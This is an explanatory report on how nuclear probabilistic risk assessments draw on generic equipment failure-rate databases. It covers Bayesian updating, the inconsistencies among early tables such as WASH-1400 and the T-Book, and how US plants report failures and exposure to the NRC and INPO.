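# Generic failure-rate databases as starting estimates for probabilistic risk assessment, and what an AI equivalent would need

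## Probabilistic risk assessment and its failure parameters

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex installation, such as a nuclear power plant, will have a serious accident. Analysts break the accident into smaller events, such as a pump failing to start or an operator missing a step. They give each event a probability or a frequency and combine the numbers into an overall risk. A single plant seldom has enough recorded failures to supply those numbers, so analysts start with estimates drawn from many plants (generic data) and revise them using the plant's own record.

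Counting past accidents, as insurers do, would be a simpler way to estimate risk than a PRA. But Smith (2022), in *U.S. Nuclear Industry Processes for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, points out that this method needs a large body of accident data, which the nuclear industry does not have. A PRA instead counts failures of components such as pumps and generators, which fail far more often than reactors melt down. This requires many inputs. Smith puts the number at about 1,000 basic events in each of the plant models that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) maintains.

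The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* distinguishes three levels of PRA. The main output of Level 1 is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. Level 2 adds the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 adds the harm to health and property. Equipment failure rates enter the calculation at Level 1.

### Two generators and a lost grid connection

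A nuclear plant needs electricity to cool its core even after the reactor has shut down, and it normally draws that power from the grid. If the grid connection fails, on-site diesel generators must start and power the safety equipment. The simplest layout in *System Study* (Ma, 2025) has two generators, each powering its own set of safety equipment. At many plants, either generator alone is enough.

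An analyst models the accident with an event tree. The tree starts from an initiating event, here the loss of offsite power, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. The tree in this example branches only once. If at least one generator works, the plant has power. If neither works, the plant is in a station blackout. A blackout is not yet core damage, so a full tree would continue through the batteries, the steam-driven pumps and the attempts to restore the grid.

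The probability at the branch comes from a fault tree. The analyst puts the system failure ("no emergency power") at the top and works down to the basic events that could cause it, linking them with logic gates. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, as when emergency power fails because generator A AND generator B fail. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, so generator A fails if it is out for maintenance OR does not start OR stops while running. To calculate the output's probability, the analyst can approximate an OR gate by adding the input probabilities if they are small, and multiplies them for an AND gate if the events are independent.

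### The kinds of parameter

The example needs four kinds of number, each with its own exposure, the denominator over which analysts count failures. The offsite-power figure below comes from *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024). The generator figures are the industry averages for emergency diesel generators in *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023).

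| Kind of parameter | Event in the example | Exposure | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating event frequency | Loss of offsite power | Years of reactor operation | 0.0236 per year |
| Failure on demand | Generator does not start | Start demands | 0.00222 per demand |
| Failure on demand | Generator starts but does not take its load and run for the first hour | Load-and-run demands | 0.00331 per demand |
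| Failure while running | Generator stops after the first hour | Running hours | 0.00118 per hour |
| Unavailability | Generator is out for test or maintenance | Hours of reactor operation | 0.0151 of the time |

An initiating event frequency is the number of times a year that the other equipment faces a challenge. All the other parameters describe how that equipment responds.

A failure on demand is a failure to do something once, when called upon. Ma notes that tests typically make up more than 95 percent of generator demands, so a generator's record may not show how reliably it starts in an emergency. To check, Ma examined the 597 emergency starts between 2003 and 2022 in which a generator had to power its equipment. None failed, whereas 1.3 failures would be expected at the industry average rate. This is reassuring, but with so few expected failures, the check could have revealed only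 a large difference between tests and emergencies.

The probability that equipment fails while running depends on how long it runs, so the analyst multiplies the hourly failure rate by the mission time, the period for which the equipment has to work. PRAs typically use 24 hours. Unavailability is the fraction of time that equipment is out of service, not a type of failure. A generator taken apart for maintenance can't supply power if the grid goes down, and at an unavailability of 0.0151, a generator is out of service for roughly 130 hours in a full year of operation.

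In the small model, maintenance contributes 0.0151 to the probability that one generator fails, failure to start 0.0022, failure in the first hour 0.0033, and failure in the remaining 23 hours 0.0271. The total is about 0.047 after removing overlaps, and more than half of it comes from the running rate. The probability that both generators fail is 0.047 × 0.047, or about 0.0022. Multiplying that by 0.0236 losses of offsite power per year gives about 0.00005 blackouts a year, or one in 19,000 years of reactor operation.

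The NRC's full plant models produce a similar estimate for the generators. Ma's system study found a mean failure probability of 0.0030 over 24 hours for plants where one of two power sources has to work. Those models also cover cooling, switchgear and causes of failure that the generators share.

Multiplying the two generators' failure probabilities assumes that they fail independently. But a common-cause failure, such as contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both machines, can disable them together. The probability that both fail can then be many times higher than the product, so PRAs include separate parameters for common-cause failure.

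### Why one plant's record is too short

Ma counted about 48 emergency generator starts per reactor-year at US plants in 2022. At 0.00222 failures per start, the expected rate is one failure to start about every nine reactor-years. The long-run rate is similar, with 289 such failures in 2,330 reactor-years, or about one every eight.

A typical plant therefore has a better than even chance of going five years without a failure, and about one chance in three of going ten. If it goes ten years with 480 successful starts, dividing failures by demands gives a probability of zero, which is unusable in a risk model. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the record rules out only probabilities above about 0.006, nearly three times the industry average. A single failure would have moved the estimate from zero to 0.0021, and a second would have doubled it. Estimating the probability to within about 20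 percent would require around 25 failures, which would take more than two centuries at the industry average rate.

Initiating events are even rarer. A plant loses offsite power during operation about once in 42 years, a rate of 0.0236 a year. Johnson and Ma counted 43 losses across all US reactors from 2009 to 2023, including those during shutdown. Thirteen of these came from six incidents that each affected more than one reactor at the same site, so the 43 losses represent only 36 separate incidents in 15 years.

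A plant can measure its own unavailability fairly quickly because maintenance hours accumulate every year whether or not anything breaks. For nearly every other parameter, analysts have to use data from other plants, usually through published tables such as NUREG/CR-6928, the NRC's collection of industry averages.

### Prior and posterior

PRA analysts who borrow industry data must decide how much weight to give a plant's own short record relative to the industry's long one. They do this with Bayes' theorem. They express what they know about a parameter before looking at the plant's data as a probability distribution, called the prior, then combine it with that data to get a second distribution, called the posterior. Both are distributions rather than single numbers because the analyst needs to represent the uncertainty as well as the best estimate.

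For a failure probability per demand, *p*, the standard choice is a beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and its density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1). If each demand fails independently with the same probability, the chance of a particular record is *p* raised to the number of failures times (1−*p*) raised to the number of successes. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions. The exponents add, and the result is another beta distribution:

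**beta(*a*, *b*) becomes beta(*a* + failures, *b* + successes)**

For a failure rate over time, λ, the standard choice is a gamma distribution. Gamma(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/*b* and a density proportional to λ^(*a*−1) × exp(−*b*λ). If the rate stays constant, the chance of a given number of failures in a given time is proportional to λ raised to the number of failures times exp(−λ × time). The same multiplication gives:

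**gamma(*a*, *b*) becomes gamma(*a* + failures, *b* + exposure time)**

Under these rules, the prior acts like an existing record of *a* failures and either *b* successes or *b* hours. The ratio of *a* to *b* sets the mean, and larger values give the prior more weight. Beta(2, 998) and beta(20, 9,980) both have a mean of 0.002, but the second takes ten times as much new evidence to shift by the same amount.

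Ma's system study applies both rules to the whole industry's generator data for 2024. The prior for failure to start was beta(23.8, 10,700), equivalent to about 24 failures in 10,700 starts. There were 8 failures in 3,828 starts that year, so the posterior was beta(31.8, 14,500), and the mean fell only slightly, from 0.00222 to 0.00219. The prior for failure while running was much weaker, at gamma(3.83, 3,250), equivalent to about 4 failures in 3,250 hours. After 6 failures in 7,589 running hours, the posterior was gamma(9.83, 10,800), and the mean fell from 0.00118 to 0.00091 per hour. Here the new data outweighed the prior by more than two to one. The same arithmetic can update a generic prior with a single plant's record, which contains far less data.

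### A shared rate or different rates

A wide prior can mean that analysts are unsure of a rate that all plants share, or that the rate really differs between plants, which is called plant-to-plant variability. More industry data will reduce uncertainty about a shared rate, but will not reduce real differences between plants, such as those between a plant on a hurricane coast and one far inland.

The offsite-power figures include an example of each. Johnson and Ma tested whether the rate of each cause of power loss differed between reactors. They found no significant differences for faults in the switchyard, the equipment that connects a plant to the grid, so they treated that rate as shared. They started from the Jeffreys prior, a standard weak prior that in effect adds half an event to the count, and nine events in 1,362 years of operation gave gamma(9.5, 1,362). The rate of weather-related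 losses did differ between reactors, so Johnson and Ma fitted a distribution to the spread between plants, a method called empirical Bayes, and obtained gamma(0.62, 83.5).

The two means are almost the same, at 0.0070 and 0.0074 losses a year, but the ranges are very different. For switchyard faults, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.0037 and 0.011, a factor of three apart. For weather, they are 0.00008 and 0.026, a factor of more than 300 apart.

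The difference matters once a plant adds its own history. For example, a plant might have lost power once in ten years of operation. If the cause was the switchyard, the updating rule raises the estimate only from 0.0070 to 0.0077, because under a shared rate one event is mostly chance. If the cause was a storm, the estimate rises from 0.0074 to 0.017, because the event is also evidence that the site's own rate is higher than average.

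If an analyst wrongly assumes that plants share a rate, a bad plant will look average, and the statistical tests only partly guard against this mistake. Johnson and Ma conclude that nine switchyard events across the US fleet are enough to rule out wide variation between plants. Moderate differences could still easily go unnoticed.

An industry-average failure rate for diesel generators can suit most plants but be far too low for a few. Ma compared the number of failures to start and to run for each manufacturer's generators with the number expected from the industry average. Six makes were consistent with the average. The four generators built by Worthington had 38 failures, where 12 were expected, and three generators of another make had 25, where about 9 were expected. Ma cautions that seven generators are a small sample, but chance is a poor explanation for differences this large.

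A plant with such machines would start from an estimate about three times too low, and its own data would correct that estimate slowly. The industry prior for failure to start is equivalent to data from about 10,700 demands. At 48 starts a year, the plant would need more than 200 years to collect that much data.

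## The early failure-rate tables and why they disagree

US regulators began WASH-1400, the first full PRA of nuclear plants, in 1972 and published it in 1975. The nuclear industry had little operating history, so the study team took failure data from the armed forces, NASA and general industry as well as from reactors. Later analysts used the resulting table of failure rates for their own plants.

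Analysts soon needed such numbers for many more studies. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners completed PRAs for Zion in 1981 and Indian Point in 1982, as Smith recounts. A PRA Procedures Guide, NUREG/CR-2300, followed in 1983. In 1986 the NRC began NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at a few reference plants. In 1988 it called for owners to examine their plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and they completed the PRAs for these individual plant examinations by 1992. The examinations then became a source of data. When INEL, a national laboratory in Idaho, studied diesel generators, it compared their operating record with figures from PRAs, plant examinations and NRC reports covering 40 percent of US plants.

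*Component Reliability Data for Use in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Tomic, 1988) collected about 1,000 failure records from 21 sources for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Some PRAs of the time used generic data alone, and others used it only as a prior, but most updated the generic figures for some components and used the rest unchanged. Tomic noted that analysts were still using WASH-1400 as a source, 13 years after its publication.

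### How analysts built the main tables

The NRC's *Failure Data* (1975), the appendix to WASH-1400 that contains the table, describes how the team estimated the failure rates. The team needed results accurate only to about a factor of ten, so it gave each rate a range instead of a single value. Analysts plotted the figures from all the sources, decided how much weight to give each one, and chose a range that covered about 90 percent of the points. They rounded each end to 1 or 3 times a power of ten. They then used the two ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve.

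The range for a diesel generator failing to start was 10 to 100 failures per 1,000 starts, with a median of 30. The range for a diesel failing while running was 0.3 to 30 failures per 1,000 hours, with a median of 3. The industrial sources for running failures gave only 0.1 to 1 per 1,000 hours, so their highest value was a third of the median the team chose.

The averages for nuclear plants came from a single year, 1972. The team started with about 700 failures and anomalies reported that year and kept the 303 that were relevant to safety and came from the 17 plants that had operated all year. Plants had recorded their history "with little view toward quantitative evaluations", so the team had to estimate how many components each plant had and how often it tested them.

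According to Tomic, reviewers later concluded that several of the ranges were too narrow. The Zion analysts therefore treated the ends of each range as the 20th and 80th percentiles. This raised the probability of a value falling outside the range from 10 percent to 40 percent.

IEEE Standard 500, published by the electrical engineers' professional body, drew heavily on expert opinion, which supplied most of the 1977 edition. For the 1984 edition, more than 200 experts contributed estimates through the Delphi method, a structured exchange of written estimates and feedback. The organisers told them to estimate only where they had no statistics, and the standard attributes about 80 percent of its data to statistical records. Each entry has a recommended value, plus high and low values that are the extreme data points rather than percentiles. The Zion analysts nevertheless used the maximum values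 in the 1977 edition as 80th percentiles.

The Swedish Reliability Data Book, known as the T-Book, used plant records. For the 1985 edition, the reactor manufacturer ASEA-ATOM examined 3,575 failure reports from Swedish plants, 590 of which described critical failures. It left out startup periods and periods of poor reporting. The failure reports came from ATV, a national reporting system for thermal power plants, and the compilers supplemented them with reports made to the regulator and information from plant staff.

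The T-Book used empirical Bayes to fit a gamma or beta distribution to the differences between components. An analyst can then update it with one component's record. For a diesel failing to start at a boiling water reactor, the distribution was beta(0.552, 67.7), equivalent to about half a failure in 68 starts. After 100 successful starts, the estimate would drop from 8.1 to 3.3 failures per 1,000 starts. The same 100 starts would hardly change the much stronger prior from recent US data.

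Several other tables reused existing figures. The guide for the NRC's Interim Reliability Evaluation Program (IREP) relied mainly on expert opinion. For NUREG-1150, analysts reviewed WASH-1400, IEEE 500, the IREP guide and several plant studies, then took each mean from one existing source. Engineers assessing the planned Sizewell B reactor in Britain used their judgment to choose values from several databases. One of these was confidential to the manufacturer Westinghouse, so Tomic could not tell how much it had influenced the results.

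Oak Ridge National Laboratory instead worked from maintenance files, collecting about 4,000 records on pumps at six US plants and about 700 on diesels, batteries and related equipment at five plants.

The NRC's own plant models still used NUREG-1150 data for some components until 2007, though those data typically described performance in the 1970s and early 1980s. The NRC's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (NUREG/CR-6928) then replaced the NUREG-1150 data.

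### The same equipment in eight tables

The figures below come from Tomic's compilation, converted to failures per 1,000 starts or per 1,000 running hours. The WASH-1400 figures are medians, and the others are means or recommended values. A dash means Tomic lists no separate figure from that source.

| Source | Diesel fails to start | Diesel fails while running | Turbine-driven pump fails to start | Turbine-driven pump fails while running |
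|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 (1975) | 30 | 3 | – | – |
| Zion plant study (1981) | 18 | 6 | 23 | 0.0076 |
| Sizewell B (1982) | 30 | 3 | 20 | 0.06 |
| IREP guide (1983) | 30 | 3 | 30 | 0.01 |
| IEEE 500 (1984) | 16 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Oak Ridge (1982 for pumps, 1985 for diesels) | 2.9 | 6.5 | 11 | 0.1 |
| T-Book (1985) | 7.7 | 5.5 | 33 | – |
| NUREG-1150 generic table (1987) | 30 | 2 | 30 | 5 |
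| **Highest divided by lowest** | **10** | **65** | **3** | **660** |

The tables agree much better on how often equipment fails to start than on how often it fails while running. One likely reason is that every test includes a start, but a test of standby equipment usually lasts only about an hour, so running hours accumulate slowly.

The pump figures show how little data can lie behind a published rate. Zion's turbine-driven pumps had run for 1,900 hours without a failure, so Zion's estimate depended heavily on a prior based on the assumption that these pumps fail about as often as motor-driven ones. The PRA for the Oconee plant used a different prior and a record of one failure in 94 hours, and its estimate was 0.99 failures per 1,000 hours, 130 times higher than Zion's. The two records alone don't justify a gap of that size, because even at Oconee's rate there was about a 15 percent chance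 of no failures in 1,900 hours at Zion.

The highest pump figure may be a mistake. Tomic's entry for NUREG-1150 attributes this rate, 5 per 1,000 hours, to the IREP guide, but the IREP entry in the same compilation is 500 times lower. Either someone miscopied a number or the two entries describe different things.

### Boundaries and definitions of failure

An analyst has to decide which parts belong to a pump before counting its failures. NUREG/CR-1205, a summary of US event reports from 1972 to 1980, covers 1,103 pump faults. Of these, 552 were in the pump, its motor or turbine, or the attached controls. The other 551 were "command faults", which arise outside that boundary, as when a turbine-driven pump loses its steam supply. Turbine-driven pumps failed to start 9.6 times per 1,000 demands if command faults are excluded, and 25 times if they are included.

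Which figure is correct depends on the fault tree. If the tree has a separate basic event for the loss of steam, the analyst needs the lower figure, because the higher one would count the same fault twice. If it has no such event, the lower figure leaves out a real cause of failure. The T-Book includes sketches of the boundaries of most components, but few other tables describe boundaries in enough detail for an analyst to tell which figure to use. Tomic ranks boundaries as the most important problem with generic data, but he thinks some experts go too far in calling them the main reason the tables disagree.

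The definition of a failure can matter even more. The Oak Ridge diesel study found only one clear failure to keep running in 2,801 hours, or 0.36 per 1,000 hours. It classified another 17 events as "improper operation". Most of these were problems, such as overheating, that would shut a diesel down during a test but not in an emergency. Counting both categories raises the rate 18-fold, to 6.5 per 1,000 hours.

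Six of the other seven tables have rates between 2 and 6 per 1,000 hours. The diesels in the Oak Ridge study look 6 to 17 times more reliable than the diesels in those six tables under the narrow definition, but slightly worse under the broad definition, which the study recommended for comparisons with other sources. The choice of definition therefore accounts for nearly all of the apparent advantage. The narrow rate is very uncertain because it includes only one failure, but it is closer to what a PRA needs, which is the chance that a diesel will stop in an emergency.

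These differences are easy to miss because the labels look so similar. Tomic found more than 100 names for failure modes in the 21 sources and reduced them to 26. Many differed only in wording, but others also differed in which failures they covered. For example, "failure to start" in both the IREP guide and the Oak Ridge study includes failures during the first half hour of running.

### Exposure, test conditions and age

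Two analysts who count the same failures may still get different rates because they divide by different exposures. Few plants recorded every start and running hour, so analysts often estimated them. The T-Book inferred the number of demands from the required test schedule and known plant disturbances. The German Risk Study had exact running times for only 11 of its 35 diesels. Those 11 averaged 76 hours a year, but the study assumed 50 hours for the rest. If the others ran as long as the measured ones, the published failure rate is too high.

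IREP calculated its per-demand figures by multiplying an hourly failure rate for idle equipment by half of an assumed one-month test interval, rather than by counting demands. It used half the interval because a fault can arise at any time between tests and remains hidden, on average, for half that time. NUREG/CR-2815, a related NRC guide, gives the hourly rate instead, at 0.1 failures per 1,000 idle hours for a turbine-driven pump failing to start. That rate implies about 36 failures per 1,000 demands with monthly tests, close to the IREP figure of 30, but about 110 with quarterly tests. An analyst who applies the IREP figure to a pump tested every three months could therefore underestimate the risk that it fails to start by a factor of three or more.

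Test data can also be a poor guide to how equipment performs in an accident. Tomic points out that analysts often apply failure rates from one-hour tests to much longer missions without evidence that the rate stays the same. In the recent US data described above, however, diesels fail almost three times as often in the first hour as in each later hour. Test records may also omit failures, because they usually don't show whether a machine started at the first attempt or only after several.

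The age of the data matters too, but changes in definition can exaggerate its effect. The WASH-1400 figure for a diesel failing to start, 30 per 1,000 demands, is almost 14 times the recent US average of 2.2. But WASH-1400 also counted diesels that started and then stopped too soon to do the job. Adding failures in the first hour of running raises the recent figure to 5.5 and shrinks the gap to a factor of about five. Part of the remaining gap is real progress, as the NRC found that component performance had improved significantly since the 1970s.

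### Medians, means and borrowed numbers

Two tables can also differ because one lists medians and the other means. In a lognormal distribution, a few very high possible values pull the mean above the median:

**mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.645**

For a diesel failing while running, the table lists WASH-1400's median of 3 failures per 1,000 hours. The 95th percentile in WASH-1400 is ten times the median, so the mean is 2.7 times the median, or about 8 failures per 1,000 hours. Listing the mean would make WASH-1400's figure the highest in its column instead of one of the lower ones.

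The mean also depends on how an analyst interprets the range. The Zion analysts treated its ends as the 20th and 80th percentiles, which changes 1.645 in the formula to 0.84 and raises the mean to 42 times the median. A change meant only to express more doubt would therefore multiply the mean by about 16. For most pumps, valves and diesels, the Zion analysts avoided this increase by taking their means from summaries of event reports and using WASH-1400 only for the spread.

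Borrowing between tables has the opposite effect and makes them look more consistent than the evidence is. Four of the eight tables list a rate of 30 per 1,000 for diesels failing to start. The Sizewell B engineers had two operating records with lower rates, 26 per 1,000 in 1,567 starts and 13 per 1,000 in 5,500 starts, which combine to about 16 per 1,000. EPRI, the US utilities' research institute, found a similar rate of 17 per 1,000 in 6,910 starts at 13 US plants. But the Sizewell B engineers also consulted WASH-1400 and settled on 30 per 1,000.

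Caution could also push borrowed numbers upward. NUREG/CR-2815 combined the IREP figures with estimates from a two-day expert workshop in 1982, and where the two disagreed, it used the higher failure rate and the wider uncertainty. German plants recorded 24 failures in about 810 starts, which gives the figure of 30 some independent support, but the four matching tables are not all independent of one another.

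Similar problems have occurred outside the nuclear industry. The Gas Technology Institute's *Statistical Review and Gap Analysis of LNG Failure Rate Table* (2017) examined the sources behind a US table for liquefied natural gas plants. Some of the table's leak and rupture rates apparently came from equipment that had merely failed to operate, and others were apparently minimum rates treated as actual rates.

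### Real uncertainty or incompatible definitions

WASH-1400 treated disagreement between sources as a measure of uncertainty. Its sources generally agreed to within a factor of 10 to 100, so most of its ranges are about that wide. The NRC also wanted the ranges to cover real differences among the 100 reactors in the study. On this view, an analyst who doesn't know which source best matches a plant should use a distribution wide enough to include all the sources.

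The Oak Ridge diesel study shows the weakness of this approach. Its figures of 0.36 and 6.5 failures per 1,000 hours come from the same machines over the same hours but use different definitions of failure, so a range between them would not express uncertainty about how often those diesels fail. The analyst can resolve the disagreement by choosing the definition that fits the fault tree, but not by collecting more data.

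But common definitions would not remove all the differences. The same study applied one definition of improper operation to all five plants, and their average rates still ranged from 2.2 to 21 per 1,000 hours. Some of that spread must be chance, since the five plants had only 17 events in total.

Service-water pumps provide stronger evidence of real differences. One plant in Tomic's compilation had 9 failures in about 140,000 running hours, while Zion had none in about 152,000. If both plants had the same failure rate, the chance that all nine failures would occur at the first plant is about 1 in 700. The comparison is imperfect because Tomic could not verify the first plant's data and neither record describes the pump's boundary. Still, real differences are plausible even between identical pumps. Risø, a Danish research laboratory, notes in a survey of reliability data that operating records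 reflect maintenance as well as the component's own reliability.

The spread between published tables is therefore a poor guide to how wide a prior should be. Mismatched definitions can make the spread too wide, as with diesels failing while running, and copying can make it too narrow, as with diesels failing to start. A better guide is the spread that remains between plants after the analyst converts the sources to one definition and discards the copies.

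This is possible only if the original records contain enough detail, and in the 1980s many did not. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Reliability Data Sources* (1989) reports that failure records frequently lacked both the period they covered and the number of demands. Many also omitted the operating conditions or had no consistent component boundaries. Later analysts could rarely recover this information, so better tables required changes in how plants reported failures.

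## How US nuclear plants report failures and count exposure

US nuclear plants now report equipment failures through two systems. Federal regulation requires them to send licensee event reports to the NRC, and these reports are public. They also send more detailed, confidential equipment records to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. Most of the component failure rates in the NRC's plant models come from the INPO records.

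### One failed start, two reporting systems

When a diesel generator fails to start in its monthly test, the plant often does not have to file a licensee event report. The regulation, 10 CFR 50.73, covers events such as an unplanned reactor shutdown or the loss of a safety function. It generally exempts the failure of a single component if redundant equipment in the same system was available. A plant with a second generator would usually have to file only in cases such as a fault that disabled both generators, or a generator that was unusable for longer than the plant's license allows.

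If the plant files a report, its staff fill in a form with the reactor's docket number, the date, the operating mode, the power level and the legal ground for reporting, and add a narrative. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), formerly INEL, manages the data for the NRC and downloads new reports every week. An administrator then compares the entries on the form with the narrative (Sattison, Wierman and colleagues, 2009, *Data Quality Assurance Program Plan for NRC Division of Risk Analysis Programs*). About 40 percent of the reports contain information that the NRC's risk studies can use.

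Plant staff report equipment failures separately, on INPO's website, where an automated "coach" guides them through the fields and later prompts them for corrections or missing information. Each record identifies the failed device and describes what happened. INPO passes the data to the NRC, and INL receives a new batch every quarter. INPO's database covered more than a million devices, including about 140,000 key components such as pumps and generators, according to *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014).

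| | Licensee event reports | Equipment records |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | NRC | INPO, which supplies the NRC under contract |
| Public access | Searchable database of reports since 1980 | Industry averages only |
| Main use in PRA | Initiating event frequencies | Component failure rates |
| Exposure | Reactor operating time | Demands and running hours |

The NRC counts initiating events solely from licensee event reports. These counts should be nearly complete, because a plant can hardly conceal an unplanned shutdown. The NRC also telephones every plant each morning to ask about its operating status, so it would soon notice a missing report. When equipment fails to start during a test, there is no such evidence outside the plant, so it enters the failure statistics only if plant staff recognize the failure and record it.

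### From NPRDS to IRIS

Before 1997, plants sent their equipment records to the Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System (NPRDS). Its designers wanted averages across many plants and components for risk assessments and for deciding how often to test equipment. The NRC later noted that the system was not originally designed for studying wear, measuring the effect of preventive maintenance or following one component through its life, although these uses were becoming important.

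NPRDS was also an indirect source for failures on demand, which NRC staff thought analysts could usually estimate from the failure rate per hour on standby. The IREP guide used the same conversion. The estimate will be wrong for a plant that tests its generators unusually often or rarely if some of the faults are caused by the stress of starting rather than by idle time.

INPO replaced NPRDS in 1997 with the Equipment Performance and Information Exchange (EPIX), which Sattison and colleagues describe as an improvement. INPO later restructured EPIX to supply data for the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, the NRC's measure of how well each plant's main safety systems perform. The index compares failures with demands and running hours, so it gave plants a regulatory reason to report exposure as well as failures. EPIX later became the INPO Consolidated Events System (ICES) and is now the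 Industry Reporting and Information System (IRIS).

The link to the index also made the data uneven. According to *US Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2017), every utility supplies what the index requires, but some supply far more than others. The record is therefore likely to be more complete for diesel generators and the main safety pumps than for equipment outside the index. If a plant leaves out some failures of a component but analysts still count its demands, the estimated industry failure rate will be too low.

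### How INL codes and checks a record

Plant staff do not write equipment records for PRA, and two plants may describe the same kind of failure differently. INL engineers therefore read the records for the components they study and classify each failure by one set of definitions. For the diesel generator, the engineer has to decide whether the engine failed to start, started but did not take its load, or stopped because of a fault outside the generator's boundary.

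The coding software shows all the documents for one plant and day together, which helps the engineer notice when a licensee event report and an INPO record describe the same failure, which would otherwise be counted twice. The software offers only the systems and components that the plant has. A second engineer reads the whole source record and checks the coding. Twice a year, the software picks a random sample of records for further review.

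By 2009, INL had coded more than 16,000 reports and records. Sattison and colleagues say that only one or two coding errors a year had turned up in its final products. That counts only the errors someone noticed, so the true number could be much higher. The plan recommended regular measurement of data quality and routine audits by an outside organization, neither of which INL had at the time.

Sattison and colleagues were more critical of the data INL received, reporting that INL routinely found problems in the EPIX records, mostly missing or inaccurate entries. Careful coding can't fully fix these problems, because INL's engineers know only what the plant wrote down.

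The failures, demands and running hours then go into the Reliability and Availability Data System (RADS), the database analysts use to estimate failure rates. According to the NRC's 2020 update of the industry averages, INL first removes or corrects suspicious demand and running-hour entries. It also separates standby equipment from equipment that normally runs, and components with many demands from those with few. RADS contains equipment failures only from 1997 onward, so its failure rates exclude the NPRDS years.

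### How plants count demands and hours

Reactor operating time is the most reliable exposure figure. Plants report their operating and shutdown hours every month, and INL's software checks that the two add up to the length of the month. INL can also compare the reported hours with the record of the NRC's morning calls.

Demands are harder to count. A plant can log each emergency start individually, because emergencies are rare. For routine tests, it may estimate the number of starts from how often it runs each test procedure. A generator with a monthly test has at least 12 starts a year, but the estimate will be too low if staff forget the extra starts that follow repairs. If a plant counts only 80 percent of its real starts, its estimated failure probability will be 25 percent too high.

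Some running hours also appear to be assumptions. *Component Reliability Data Issues for Continued Discussion with NRC* (Kiper, Trull and Degonish, 2020) reproduces the data behind the NRC's 2015 averages. The data include five engine-driven compressors with 2,122 starts and exactly 2,122 running hours recorded for the first hour after starting. Someone probably assigned one hour to each start.

Analysts must extrapolate far beyond most recorded diesel generator runs to cover the usual 24-hour mission. In the same data, the generators took their load 65,993 times and ran for 133,976 hours after the first hour, or about two hours per run. Plants also carry out some longer endurance tests.

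For less common equipment, an analyst may find the failures in the database but have to work out the exposure separately. *Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability* (Eide, 2016) covers electronic parts in Westinghouse reactor protection systems. Eide got the failure data for 1998 to 2015 from INPO's records, but had to use other sources for how many plants had the equipment, how many parts each plant contained and how often plants tested them.

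Unavailability estimates come from data that plants report for the NRC's oversight of their performance. Ma used the Mitigating Systems Performance Index for the years since 2002 and an older indicator for 1998 to 2001.

Even an accurate count of tests may be the wrong denominator. For relief valves, which open to release excess pressure, the NRC's 2020 update counts only real demands, because they represent how the valves perform in place better than tests do. This makes the data more relevant but much scarcer. The NRC could hardly do the same for diesel generators, since nearly all their starts are tests.

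### The owners' objections

The companies that own pressurized water reactors, the more common of the two US designs, use the NRC's averages in their own PRAs. Their association, the PWR Owners Group, examined the 2015 averages and sent the NRC a list of problems, *Component Reliability Data Issues for Discussion with NRC Research* (2020). Kiper and colleagues presented several of these problems, with figures, at a meeting in June 2020.

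One objection concerned 1,311 motor-driven pumps that the NRC classed as standby equipment. They had 482,206 recorded starts and about 20 million running hours after the first hour of each run. That is more than 40 hours per start, and pumps that run only in tests and emergencies could not have run for that long. The group also included pumps used in normal operation, such as those that remove heat from a reactor after shutdown, and these probably contributed most of the hours.

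The mixture matters for a pump that normally stands idle, such as one that sprays water inside the containment building during an accident. In the pooled data, the hourly failure rate is 15 times higher during the first hour than afterward. Using both rates gives a probability of about 0.0003 that the pump stops during a 24-hour mission. But if the lower rate reflects only the pumps in regular use, and the first-hour rate applies to a normally idle pump for the whole mission, the probability is about 0.0026. With failures to start included, the total would rise from 0.0010 to 0.0034. This is a pessimistic case, but the pooled data can't rule it out.

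Other entries were wrong. For standby chillers, the data listed 61 failures in 279,348 hours for the first hour of running, and the same figures for all later hours. Kiper and colleagues called the identical figures suspect. The first-hour running time is also impossible, because the chillers had only 20,433 starts and each start can add at most one first hour. If all 61 failures occurred in the first hour, the true rate would be at least 14 times the listed one. The data for standby compressors had the same error, with 23,363 starts and nearly 1.7 million hours listed as first hours. An automatic comparison of starts with first-hour running time would have caught both errors.

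The owners also questioned how INL classified failures. In one monthly test, a diesel generator developed an oil leak after about ten minutes, and operators shut it down when the leak grew to a steady stream. INL coded this as a failure to load and run, the category for failures in the first hour. Kiper and colleagues argued that it should count toward the hourly running rate instead, because the pipe coupling had probably weakened over many hours of earlier tests and the leak could just as easily have started late in a real emergency.

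To show the effect, they assumed that half of the 239 first-hour diesel failures were of this kind. The running rate rose from 1.37 to 1.52 failures per 1,000 hours, and the probability of an early failure fell by half. These changes nearly cancel, so the probability that a generator fails during a 24-hour mission, including failures to start, rises only from about 0.038 to 0.041. Only a review of the individual records could establish the actual fraction.

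For turbine-driven pumps, Kiper and colleagues suggested combining the first hour with the later hours because the later data were limited. This would raise the estimated probability of a running failure in 24 hours from about 0.051 to 0.069. The case for combining them is weaker than the case for reclassifying the oil leak, because the failure rates in the two periods appear to differ. The pumps failed 61 times in 18,025 first hours and 23 times in 11,205 later hours. If the underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20.

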